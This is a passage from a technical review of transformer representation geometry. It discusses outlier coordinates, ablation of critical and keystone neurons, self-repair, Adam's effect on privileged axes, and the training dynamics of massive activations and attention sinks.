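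## Removing one coordinate or a few neurons: similarity scores and behaviour

A direction can account for most of the squared length of a set of representations and still have little effect on what the model predicts. Researchers can measure these separately by deleting a coordinate either from a similarity score, which leaves the model unchanged, or from the running model, which changes what later layers compute. The two deletions often give different results.

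### Coordinates that dominate similarity scores

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ / (‖u‖‖v‖) + u₂v₂ / (‖u‖‖v‖) + … 

A single large coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. The vectors (30, 1, 2, 2) and (30, 2, −1, −2) have a cosine of 0.99, but it falls to −0.44 when the first coordinate is removed from both.

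Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. They did this for four transformers with 768 coordinates each and for two older sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe. They then removed the coordinates with the largest terms, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

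| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the largest | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |
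| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 99.8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 99% | 95% |

A coordinate with nearly the same large value at every token raises all the cosines but barely changes their order. GPT-2's largest coordinate behaves mostly like this, since the other 767 still explain 82% of the variation in the cosines. BERT's largest coordinate varies widely from token to token, so it determines which pairs count as similar, and almost none of the original pattern remains without it. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions using Euclidean distance instead of the cosine.

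They follow earlier work in calling the average cosine "anisotropy", but it is not the same as the largest share p₁. If we first rescale every vector to length 1, p₁ is at least as large as the average cosine, because the average squared length along the cloud's mean direction is at least that large. In XLNet's layer 11, one direction therefore holds at least 98% of the squared length of the rescaled cloud.

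Deleting a coordinate changes the cloud by a rank-one matrix, since only one column of that matrix is nonzero. Interlacing therefore applies to a coordinate as it does to a neuron, so one coordinate can be directly responsible for at most one dominant direction.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing the vectors before comparing them, by subtracting each coordinate's average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example above, if the first coordinate averages 30, subtracting the average makes it 0 in both vectors, so the other three determine the similarity. After standardizing, cosines agreed better with people's judgments of how similar words are, and the quality of the representations no longer seemed to decline in late layers.

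Standardizing is one of the few common operations that depend on the axes. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset in any basis, but dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation helps only if the excess variation lies along a few axes. After a random rotation, that variation would be spread roughly equally across all coordinates, and the division would leave the dominant direction in place. So if the division accounts for much of the improvement, the dominant directions must line up with the native axes.

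### Newer models

Recent models differ widely in how extreme their coordinates are. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied 25 models and counted how many perpendicular directions were needed at each layer to capture between 50% and 95% of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count collapsed in the middle layers, where very few directions captured even 95%, and rose again in the last layers. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2, it declined gradually. The collapse coincided with extreme coordinate values, which reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

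Llama 3 8B produces massive activations mostly at the special token that opens a text, and Li and Subramani excluded that token by taking vectors only at the words of each sentence. Qwen2.5 adds no such token by default, so its first word probably receives the extreme values. If so, a few long vectors at the start of sentences could account for much of the collapse, without any flattening of the other words' vectors. Grammatical information survives. Halfway through Qwen2.5 1.5B, a linear classifier recognized features such as tense and number with 96% accuracy, compared with 97% in Llama 3 8B.

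A single coordinate can also distort comparisons between layers. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. For each token, they computed the cosine similarity between its vectors at two layers. Early layers looked almost identical over stretches of 15 layers or more. Coordinate 3848 was largely responsible, because it had a very large value at every position, up to five times the next largest. When they left it out, much of the similarity disappeared, although LLaDA's layers remained more alike than those of Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, which has nearly the same architecture, leaving out the largest coordinate barely changed the result.

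### Zeroing a coordinate in the running model

Timkey and van Schijndel also set coordinates to zero one at a time in each transformer's last four layers. They measured how much the predicted probabilities changed using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer.

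The experiment could not detect any influence that a large coordinate has by shrinking the others. LayerNorm divides by the vector's length, then applies a learned scale and constant to each coordinate. The method zeroed the coordinate through that scale and constant, so the divisor still included it.

In newer models, one coordinate can matter far more. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, zeroed each coordinate in turn at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, they ranked the coordinates by how much accuracy fell on 50 questions. They also ranked coordinates by their average size on 50 other questions per subject.

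| Coordinate zeroed | Accuracy of Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy of Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Most harmful | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| Second most harmful | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Tenth most harmful | 52.4% | 69.0% |
| Hundredth most harmful | 54.3% | 72.0% |
| Largest by size | 45.1% | 35.8% |
| Second largest by size | 51.3% | 23.4% |

MMLU questions have four options, so Qwen3 8B without its most harmful coordinate did no better than guessing.

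The accuracy drops are somewhat too large for the coordinates whose removal did the most harm, because Roh and colleagues appear to have ranked and scored those coordinates on the same 50 questions. Each question is worth two points, so removing some of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates will look harmful by chance. At 38 of the ranks, removing a coordinate appeared to raise accuracy by at least two points, which is probably also noise.

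Ranking coordinates by size avoids this problem. In their text, Roh and colleagues report a drop of 11.4 points after removing the largest coordinate but do not name the model. It must be Gemma, because Qwen lost 37.6 points without its largest coordinate and 49.9 without its second largest. Ranking by size therefore reduces Gemma's loss from 14.6 points to 11.4. Qwen's loss falls only from 51.3 to 49.9 if we use its second-largest coordinate, so most of the effect is real. Size is also a good guide in general, since the 100 largest coordinates included 89% of the ten most harmful ones.

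This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the dominant coordinates matter little to the predictions, but the studies used different models and interventions. Timkey and van Schijndel changed one late layer at a time, whereas Roh and colleagues zeroed the coordinate at every layer, so later layers could not restore it. In a model with massive activations, doing this would also remove those activations from the first token and probably disrupt the attention sinks they support.

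Removing one coordinate can have very different effects on models with nearly the same architecture. Conzelmann and colleagues removed coordinate 3848 from LLaDA-8B and tested it on part of GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 83% to 0%, and the model answered a question about buying glasses by repeating the word "buy". Removing the largest coordinate of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy only from 83% to 79%.

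None of this isolates a neuron, because many neurons and attention heads contribute to each coordinate.

### Critical neurons

Two studies removed units inside the layers. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the token vectors of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed units cumulatively, one at a time from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

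This took removing between 3 and 45 units. In conference slides also titled *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the range as 3 to 10, which covers 15 of the 21 models. Removing three units from Gemma 7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. In their abstract, Qin and colleagues mention a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude alongside a 72-billion-parameter model, but the perplexity of Qwen2.5 72B rose only from 10 to 22,400. Raising Qwen2.5 32B's perplexity from 7 to 101 took 45 units.

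Zeroing any one of the units had little effect, but the model failed suddenly once enough of them were removed. The units may be redundant. If several contribute to the same massive activation, the others may supply enough of it when one is removed. Most of the units lie in MLP down-projections in the first and last layers, and the super weights described earlier also lie in down-projections. Redundancy must vary between models, though, because Yu and colleagues made Llama 7B fail by removing a single weight.

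Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks after the removal. Random guessing would score about 25% on one of them, GPQA Diamond, which offers four answers per question. The models scored zero because incoherent responses count as failures. The result shows that they could no longer write usable text, which is different from having lost specific knowledge. OLMo 7B, for example, could still choose among fixed answers after losing its super weights.

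### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for units that are highly active on every kind of task. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages, and kept the units that ranked among the most active in their layer and module for all four. They then zeroed a growing share of these units until the model failed, and called this small set keystone neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 30, its instruction-tuned version has 90, and Qwen2.5 7B has 966. Repeating the search with different prompts gave nearly the same set for most models.

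Zeroing the 90 units in the instruction-tuned Llama reduced its scores on four benchmarks to zero and raised its perplexity on web text from 11.8 to 522. Zeroing 90 random units lowered its MMLU score only from 71.3% to 70.6%.

Qwen3 8B also scored zero on all four benchmarks after its 126 keystone neurons were removed, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 when random units were removed. The model could therefore still predict ordinary text fairly well. The benchmark scores may have fallen further because the benchmarks require a model to write its own answer, so an early mistake affects every later token, whereas a perplexity test always supplies the correct preceding text. The small rise in perplexity also makes it unlikely that the representations of ordinary text had lost most of their structure.

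Neither study is limited to MLP neurons. Ji and colleagues count each row or column of the weight matrices, including those of attention, as a unit. This gives 1.25 million units in Llama 3.1 8B, nearly three times its number of MLP neurons. Qin and colleagues' percentages imply about 226 million units in Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size. If they zeroed the outputs of the down-projection, as seems likely, each unit they removed was a coordinate of the MLP's output vector, not a neuron.

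The two studies also differ on how much activity matters. When Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 of the most active units in three 70-billion-parameter models, perplexity rose only modestly. Ji and colleagues ranked units by activity within each layer and module, and required high activity on all four prompts. How researchers choose units thus strongly affects what they find.

### Why a collapse is weak evidence about geometry

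The model computes its output from the final layer's vectors, so if the output collapses, those vectors must have changed. But this does not show that the removed unit shaped their geometry, because the later layers may have received inputs they cannot process.

Suppose a coordinate has the value 100 at every token, and each token's other coordinates together have length 50. Zeroing that coordinate leaves all the distances between tokens' representations unchanged. But normalization had been dividing by a number proportional to √(100² + 50²), or about 112, and now divides by one proportional to 50. The other coordinates therefore reach the next layer about 2.2 times as large as before, and that layer no longer receives the constant. A model could easily fail as a result, even though the geometry is intact where the coordinate was removed. Conzelmann and colleagues liken LLaDA's coordinate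 3848 to a learned constant of this kind.

Replacing a unit's value removes information and pushes later activations outside their usual range. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared ways of replacing values, applying them to a random half of the values that attention heads produce just before their output projection. Before any replacement, Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly.

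| Replacement value | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The unit's most common value | 51.3% |
| The unit's average | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Its value on unrelated or random text | 17.9% to 27.0% |

The choice of replacement value makes a difference of up to 33 points. Replacing activations with zero or with their average gave similar results because most of these units have activations centred on zero. Keystone neurons have activations far from zero, so the choice should matter more for them.

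Ji and colleagues partly addressed this objection. In the instruction-tuned Llama, they replaced the keystone activations with each unit's average over a response, or with its value at the first generated token, and the benchmark scores were still zero. They conclude that the exact value at each token matters. This is surprising because they also report that keystone activations vary little relative to their average, so replacing them with that average should change little. They averaged absolute values when selecting the units. If they used the same average as the replacement, every unit with a negative activation would have changed sign, which may partly explain the result.

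An ablation can also have a smaller effect on the output than on the representations, because later components compensate for the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of a single attention head with that head's output on unrelated text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For many heads in later layers, the logit of the correct next token fell by less than the head had directly contributed to it. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. Ablating heads in early layers often did additional damage downstream.

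Normalization accounts for part of the repair, possibly 30%. If S is the scale factor before the ablation, S′ the factor after it, and ΔDE the change in the head's direct contribution, then, with everything else held fixed,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head shortens the vector, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale makes up nearly two-fifths of the loss. A few MLP neurons, different ones for different prompts, make up another part because they no longer cancel what the head used to write.

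Rushing and Nanda studied attention heads, but the same formula applies to anything a component adds to the residual stream, including a single neuron's output. A neuron may therefore change the vectors in the layers between it and the model's output even if removing it hardly affects the predictions.

Accuracy and perplexity therefore can't replace a comparison of the intact and ablated models' vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel came closest to such a comparison. They measured how much single coordinates influence cosine similarity and how zeroing those coordinates affects predictions. But they measured similarity only in the intact model, and they removed coordinates, not MLP neurons.

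## Training experiments: what fixes the geometry during learning

The statistics of a text can determine how word vectors are arranged, but a training run also involves an optimizer, an architecture and a random seed. Researchers have retrained models while varying each of these to see which parts of the geometry change.

### The optimizer and the native axes

Elhage and colleagues found outlying coordinates in a 200-million-parameter transformer and looked for their cause. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the model's 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude somewhere in a test batch. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would instead spread over all the coordinates.

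They tested for special axes by measuring the kurtosis of each token's vector, which is the average fourth power of its values, measured from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If features lie in random directions, the values follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with one value of 20 and 1,279 values of size 1 has a kurtosis of about 73. The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

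LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, since it depends slightly on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single learned scale and does not subtract the mean. The new model performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Limited numerical precision was another. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model's weights, which changed its loss by much less than a new random seed does. They then trained two models with built-in rotations:

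- In the shared-rotation model, one fixed random rotation separated the axes of the residual stream from the axes inside the layers.
- In the independent-rotation model, every read from the residual stream and every write to it had its own rotation.

The shared-rotation and independent-rotation models both reached the baseline's loss, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues examined the shared-rotation model along the layers' internal axes, they found outliers as heavy as the baseline's. The independent-rotation model had only slight ones. The outliers thus follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, and most of the effect depends on many layers using the same axes.

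Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update, but they did not train a model without Adam. Caples and Neuhaus did so in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which moves the weights along an average of recent gradients. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

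This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model, though Caples and Neuhaus generalize to transformers from one very small example. Caples also guesses that a model trained with Adam would keep its special axes if training continued with SGD, because SGD treats all directions alike and so would not remove an existing alignment.

### How separate scaling could favour an axis

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient. With learning rate η and a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero, it changes the weight by

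−η · m / (√v + ε)

A weight whose gradient is small but always has the same sign therefore moves about as fast as one whose gradient is large and steady. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves, because the positive and negative gradients cancel in m but their squares do not cancel in v.

Suppose two weights control how strongly a neuron writes to coordinates 1 and 2. The first weight's gradient is 0.01 at every step, and the second's alternates between 1 and −1. SGD moves the first weight by 0.01 times the learning rate at each step. Adam divides 0.01 by √0.0001, so it moves the first weight by 1 times the learning rate.

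Rotating the same situation by 53 degrees, as in the earlier example, points the steady pull along (0.6, 0.8) and the noise along (−0.8, 0.6), so both weights now receive part of the noise. Adam divides the steady gradients of 0.006 and 0.008 by about 0.8 and 0.6, and its progress along the steady direction drops to 0.015 per step, about 66 times slower than before. SGD still moves 0.01 per step.

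Under Adam, a steady gradient changes the weights fastest when it lies along an axis with little other gradient. If many layers share their axes, they can all strengthen the same coordinate, which would fit the results with rotated layers. This is one possible explanation, but Caples and Neuhaus list the mechanism as an open question.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) isolates the effect of Adam's separate scaling of each weight more directly. An attention head's scores depend on its query and key weights only through their product, so applying the same rotation to both doesn't change the head's behaviour. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by such rotations. The two models in each pair stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, and also under a variant of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights.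 Under ordinary Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products were 56% apart. This result concerns the axes inside a head rather than those of the residual stream, where Singh did not test for outliers.

The optimizer may also affect shape. Singh tested nine optimizers on a simpler problem, recovering a 40-by-40 matrix of rank three from too few measurements to determine it. The optimizers whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes came closer to the true matrix, with errors below 0.3, while Adam's error was at least 0.56 at every learning rate that fitted the data. Adam's solutions had higher rank. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate scale for each parameter with a shared one, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.20. Adam also learned higher-rank attention updates in transformers, so it could affect more than the orientation of the cloud.

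### A larger model without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. They wanted to compress the model's numbers to 4 bits without losing its abilities, which outliers make difficult. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After compression, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The changes added only 2% overhead to training.

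Park and colleagues made three changes at once, so their result doesn't show which one removed the outliers. They replaced Adam with Muon, which sets all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix's averaged gradient to 1. Singh shows that rotating the gradients rotates Muon's updates in the same way. Park and colleagues also gave RMSNorm a single scale and added a learned projection after the stored token vectors. The single scale was probably not enough on its own, since the outliers in Elhage and colleagues' model survived a similar change.

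A cloud of representations can have a dominant direction even when its excess kurtosis is near zero, because a rotation can remove the excess without changing the anisotropy. For example, a very long first-token vector spread evenly over all the coordinates would pass the kurtosis test and still dominate the cloud. Park and colleagues showed that the choice of training method can remove extreme coordinates from a fairly large model, but not that it can remove a dominant direction.

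### Retraining with a different normalization

Changing the architecture can also remove extreme values. Sun and colleagues, who traced massive activations to a quadratic amplifier in the MLP, also trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. In the standard design, called pre-norm, each attention or MLP block normalizes its input but not its output, so nothing limits the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream.

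| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with an attention sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function applied to each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives predicted text as well as the standard model and had about as many attention sinks or more, but their largest activations were 7 to 41 times smaller. If the largest activation makes up nearly all of the first token's length and the other tokens' vectors keep the same length, a 41-fold cut lowers the norm ratio c about 1,700-fold. The ordinary tokens would then probably set the dominant direction. Sun and colleagues did not report the lengths of the other vectors or the anisotropy, so we can't confirm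 this.

Sun and colleagues also changed the MLP. With an older ungated design, the largest activation was 3,369, close to the standard value. A model with only attention layers, and so no MLP neurons, still developed an activation of 637 and had attention sinks in 73.9% of its heads. Neurons are thus not necessary for massive activations, but they make the activations much larger and produce them in one step, whereas attention layers build them up gradually.

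Other changes separated the two phenomena further. When each head had a gate that could turn down its output depending on the current token's vector, sinks fell to 6.4% of heads and the largest activation to 186, with no loss in perplexity. Training the model to predict only tokens that had at least 1,024 tokens before them also reduced sinks, to 13.0% of heads, but raised the largest activation to 38,470, again at the same perplexity.

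The gating result supports the view that sinks serve to switch heads off, since most sinks disappear once the model has a direct way to do so. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) notes an earlier experiment that also supports this view, in which small GPT-2 models did not form massive activations when researchers added learnable constant keys and values to their attention.

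### Outliers in a protected channel

Vemula nevertheless argues that massive activations serve a function and are hard to eliminate by design. The model uses the residual stream both as working space and to assemble its answer. If massive activations arise because the model needs something stable in a space that every layer can overwrite, a separate channel for the answer should make them unnecessary.

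To test this, Vemula split the stream into two channels. Layers read from a scratch channel and can write to or erase from it. A gate then adds some of the scratch channel's contents to a protected channel. No layer can overwrite the protected channel, and the model predicts the next token from it alone. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and compared them at matched loss with a standard model and with one that normalizes its queries and keys.

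Three measures describe the most prominent coordinate at 290 million parameters. The size ratio is the largest average coordinate size divided by the median. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the most prominent. First-token concentration is the most prominent coordinate's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

| Model and channel | Size ratio | Persistence | First-token concentration |
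|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Split stream, scratch channel | 17.8 | 0.50 | 2.63 |
| Split stream, protected channel | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Protected channel with a penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |

An outlier appeared in the protected channel, in the same coordinate as in the scratch channel, and the 160-million-parameter model gave a similar result. Vemula concludes that models will rebuild the outlier wherever they read out their answer. However, the protected channel is a running sum of the scratch channel's contents, passed through a map that starts as an exact copy, so any outlier in the scratch channel will tend to carry over even if the model has no use for it there.

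The penalty's effect has a similar explanation. If the model writes to the protected channel less often, the channel changes less from layer to layer, so the same coordinate stays the most prominent. This alone would raise persistence to 0.96.

The comparison with massive activations is also loose. In the standard model the outlier is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it lacks one of their defining properties. The protected channel's size ratio of 7.0 is close to the 6.8 that Vemula counts as successful suppression. Perplexity was about 41 for the smaller models and 56 for the larger ones, which suggests that the larger models were undertrained. Vemula trained only one model per configuration.

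Sun and colleagues' evidence is stronger, since their models are more than 20 times larger and developed real massive activations. The two studies also disagree less than they seem to, because Vemula too found that normalizing queries and keys shrinks the outliers. The split stream keeps the pre-norm design in its scratch channel, so extreme values can still accumulate without limit, which is the condition Sun and colleagues identified. Vemula's experiment therefore shows mainly that separating working space from the answer does not remove outliers. Sinks persisted in Sun and colleagues' retrained models, which suggests that models may need some constant signal at the first token, but not a huge value to carry it.

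### The life cycle of a massive activation

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed these values through training. They trained a 51-million-parameter model for 40,000 steps and analyzed published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The coordinates that end up with the extreme values emerge early in training. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest value at the first token moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. In Pythia 410M, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. However, the general advantage of native axes in Pythia models grew most after about step 30,000.

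Weight decay limits how large the values become. At each step, training pushes up the weights that write to a coordinate, and weight decay shrinks them by a fraction proportional to its strength λ. McClendon and colleagues assume that an activation of size m is proportional to the length of those weights, and that the push, as a fraction of that length, falls as c/m² for some constant c. Growth stops when the two are equal:

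c / m² = λ, so m = √(c/λ)

Quadrupling the weight decay λ should therefore halve the peak. In experiments with λ between 0.05 and 0.4, the peak followed this rule closely. But the exponent in c/m² was chosen to match these measurements, so the agreement does not independently confirm the model.

In a more direct test, McClendon and colleagues started from a checkpoint near the peak and trained for 8,000 more steps with and without weight decay, keeping the learning rate constant. The typical coordinate at the first token kept growing without weight decay but shrank by 11% with it. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models fit this account, since their largest activation was 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it.

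The formula does not explain why the activation falls after its peak. In the 51-million-parameter model, the writing weights grew in length from 10.8 to 11.5 even as the activation fell. McClendon and colleagues could not determine why it fell.

Adam's scaling also seems to maintain the extreme values. In Pythia 410M, the raw gradients would make the large coordinates' writing weights grow by a fraction of about 0.0001, far less than the weight decay of 0.01 removes. When McClendon and colleagues divided each weight's gradient by its typical size, as Adam does, the resulting growth exceeded the decay for the large coordinates and was near zero for random ones. This matches the worked example, in which Adam magnified a small but steady gradient.

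Competition between coordinates then leaves only a few of them large. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 in Pythia 410M, the three largest coordinates' share of the first token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. The total length peaked and then declined, so the surviving coordinates did not simply gain what the others lost. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates survived and others collapsed, since Adam's push was about the same for both.

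### Which coordinate wins

The winning coordinates depend on the random seed.

| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates at the sink token |
|---|---|---|
| 51M | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia 410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia 410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia 410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three Pythia models share none of their top three coordinates. Singh's analysis of Adam helps to explain why. Adam's updates depend on the axes, but reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs reorders or flips the updates in the same way. Adam can therefore favour the axes in general without favouring any particular one, and small random differences at the start of training determine which coordinates become the top ones.

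Which coordinates become extreme affects the orientation of the cloud of tokens but not its shape, because reordering all the tokens' coordinates in the same way leaves the distances between them unchanged. McClendon and colleagues found that the number of extreme coordinates, the layer where they appear and the position of the sink token also varied across seeds, so the seed can affect the shape too. The layer matters most here because it determines where in the network the first token begins to dominate the cloud.

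Training seems to regulate the length of the sink token's vector rather than any one coordinate. All later tokens can attend to the first token, so during training it receives gradients from all of them. Normalization divides those gradients by the vector's length, so a long vector shrinks them. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time in the 51-million-parameter model, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the vector's remaining length, whichever coordinate they removed.

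They also lengthened the vector in two separate runs and continued training for 300 steps. In the first run, they doubled the weights that write to the largest coordinate. In the second, they enlarged the top 16 coordinates together until the vector was as long as in the first. Training removed 73% of the added length in the first run and 71% in the second. The model they used has many coordinates of similar size, so the results may not apply to fully trained models, where a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

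Attention to the first token can also depend on several coordinates together. In Pythia 410M at step 16,000, removing any one of the three leading coordinates lowered average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

McClendon and colleagues infer that if developers suppress one extreme coordinate, the sink will form again on others, and they say their seed experiments confirm this. But those experiments compared separate training runs and did not suppress a coordinate partway through one. When they set the writing weights of the largest coordinate to zero in the 51-million-parameter model, further training rebuilt that same coordinate. Chance may decide which coordinate the sink first forms on, but the choice is no longer arbitrary once other layers have learned to read from that coordinate.

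The same reasoning probably applies to MLP neurons, although McClendon and colleagues studied coordinates, grouping together all the weights that write to each one. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves a model's computation unchanged, so nothing in the architecture singles out neuron 7890 of Llama 2 7B. The original Llama 7B has nearly the same design and also has a single super weight, but in a different layer. A model may therefore reliably develop a neuron that lengthens the first token's vector, though not the same neuron in every training run.
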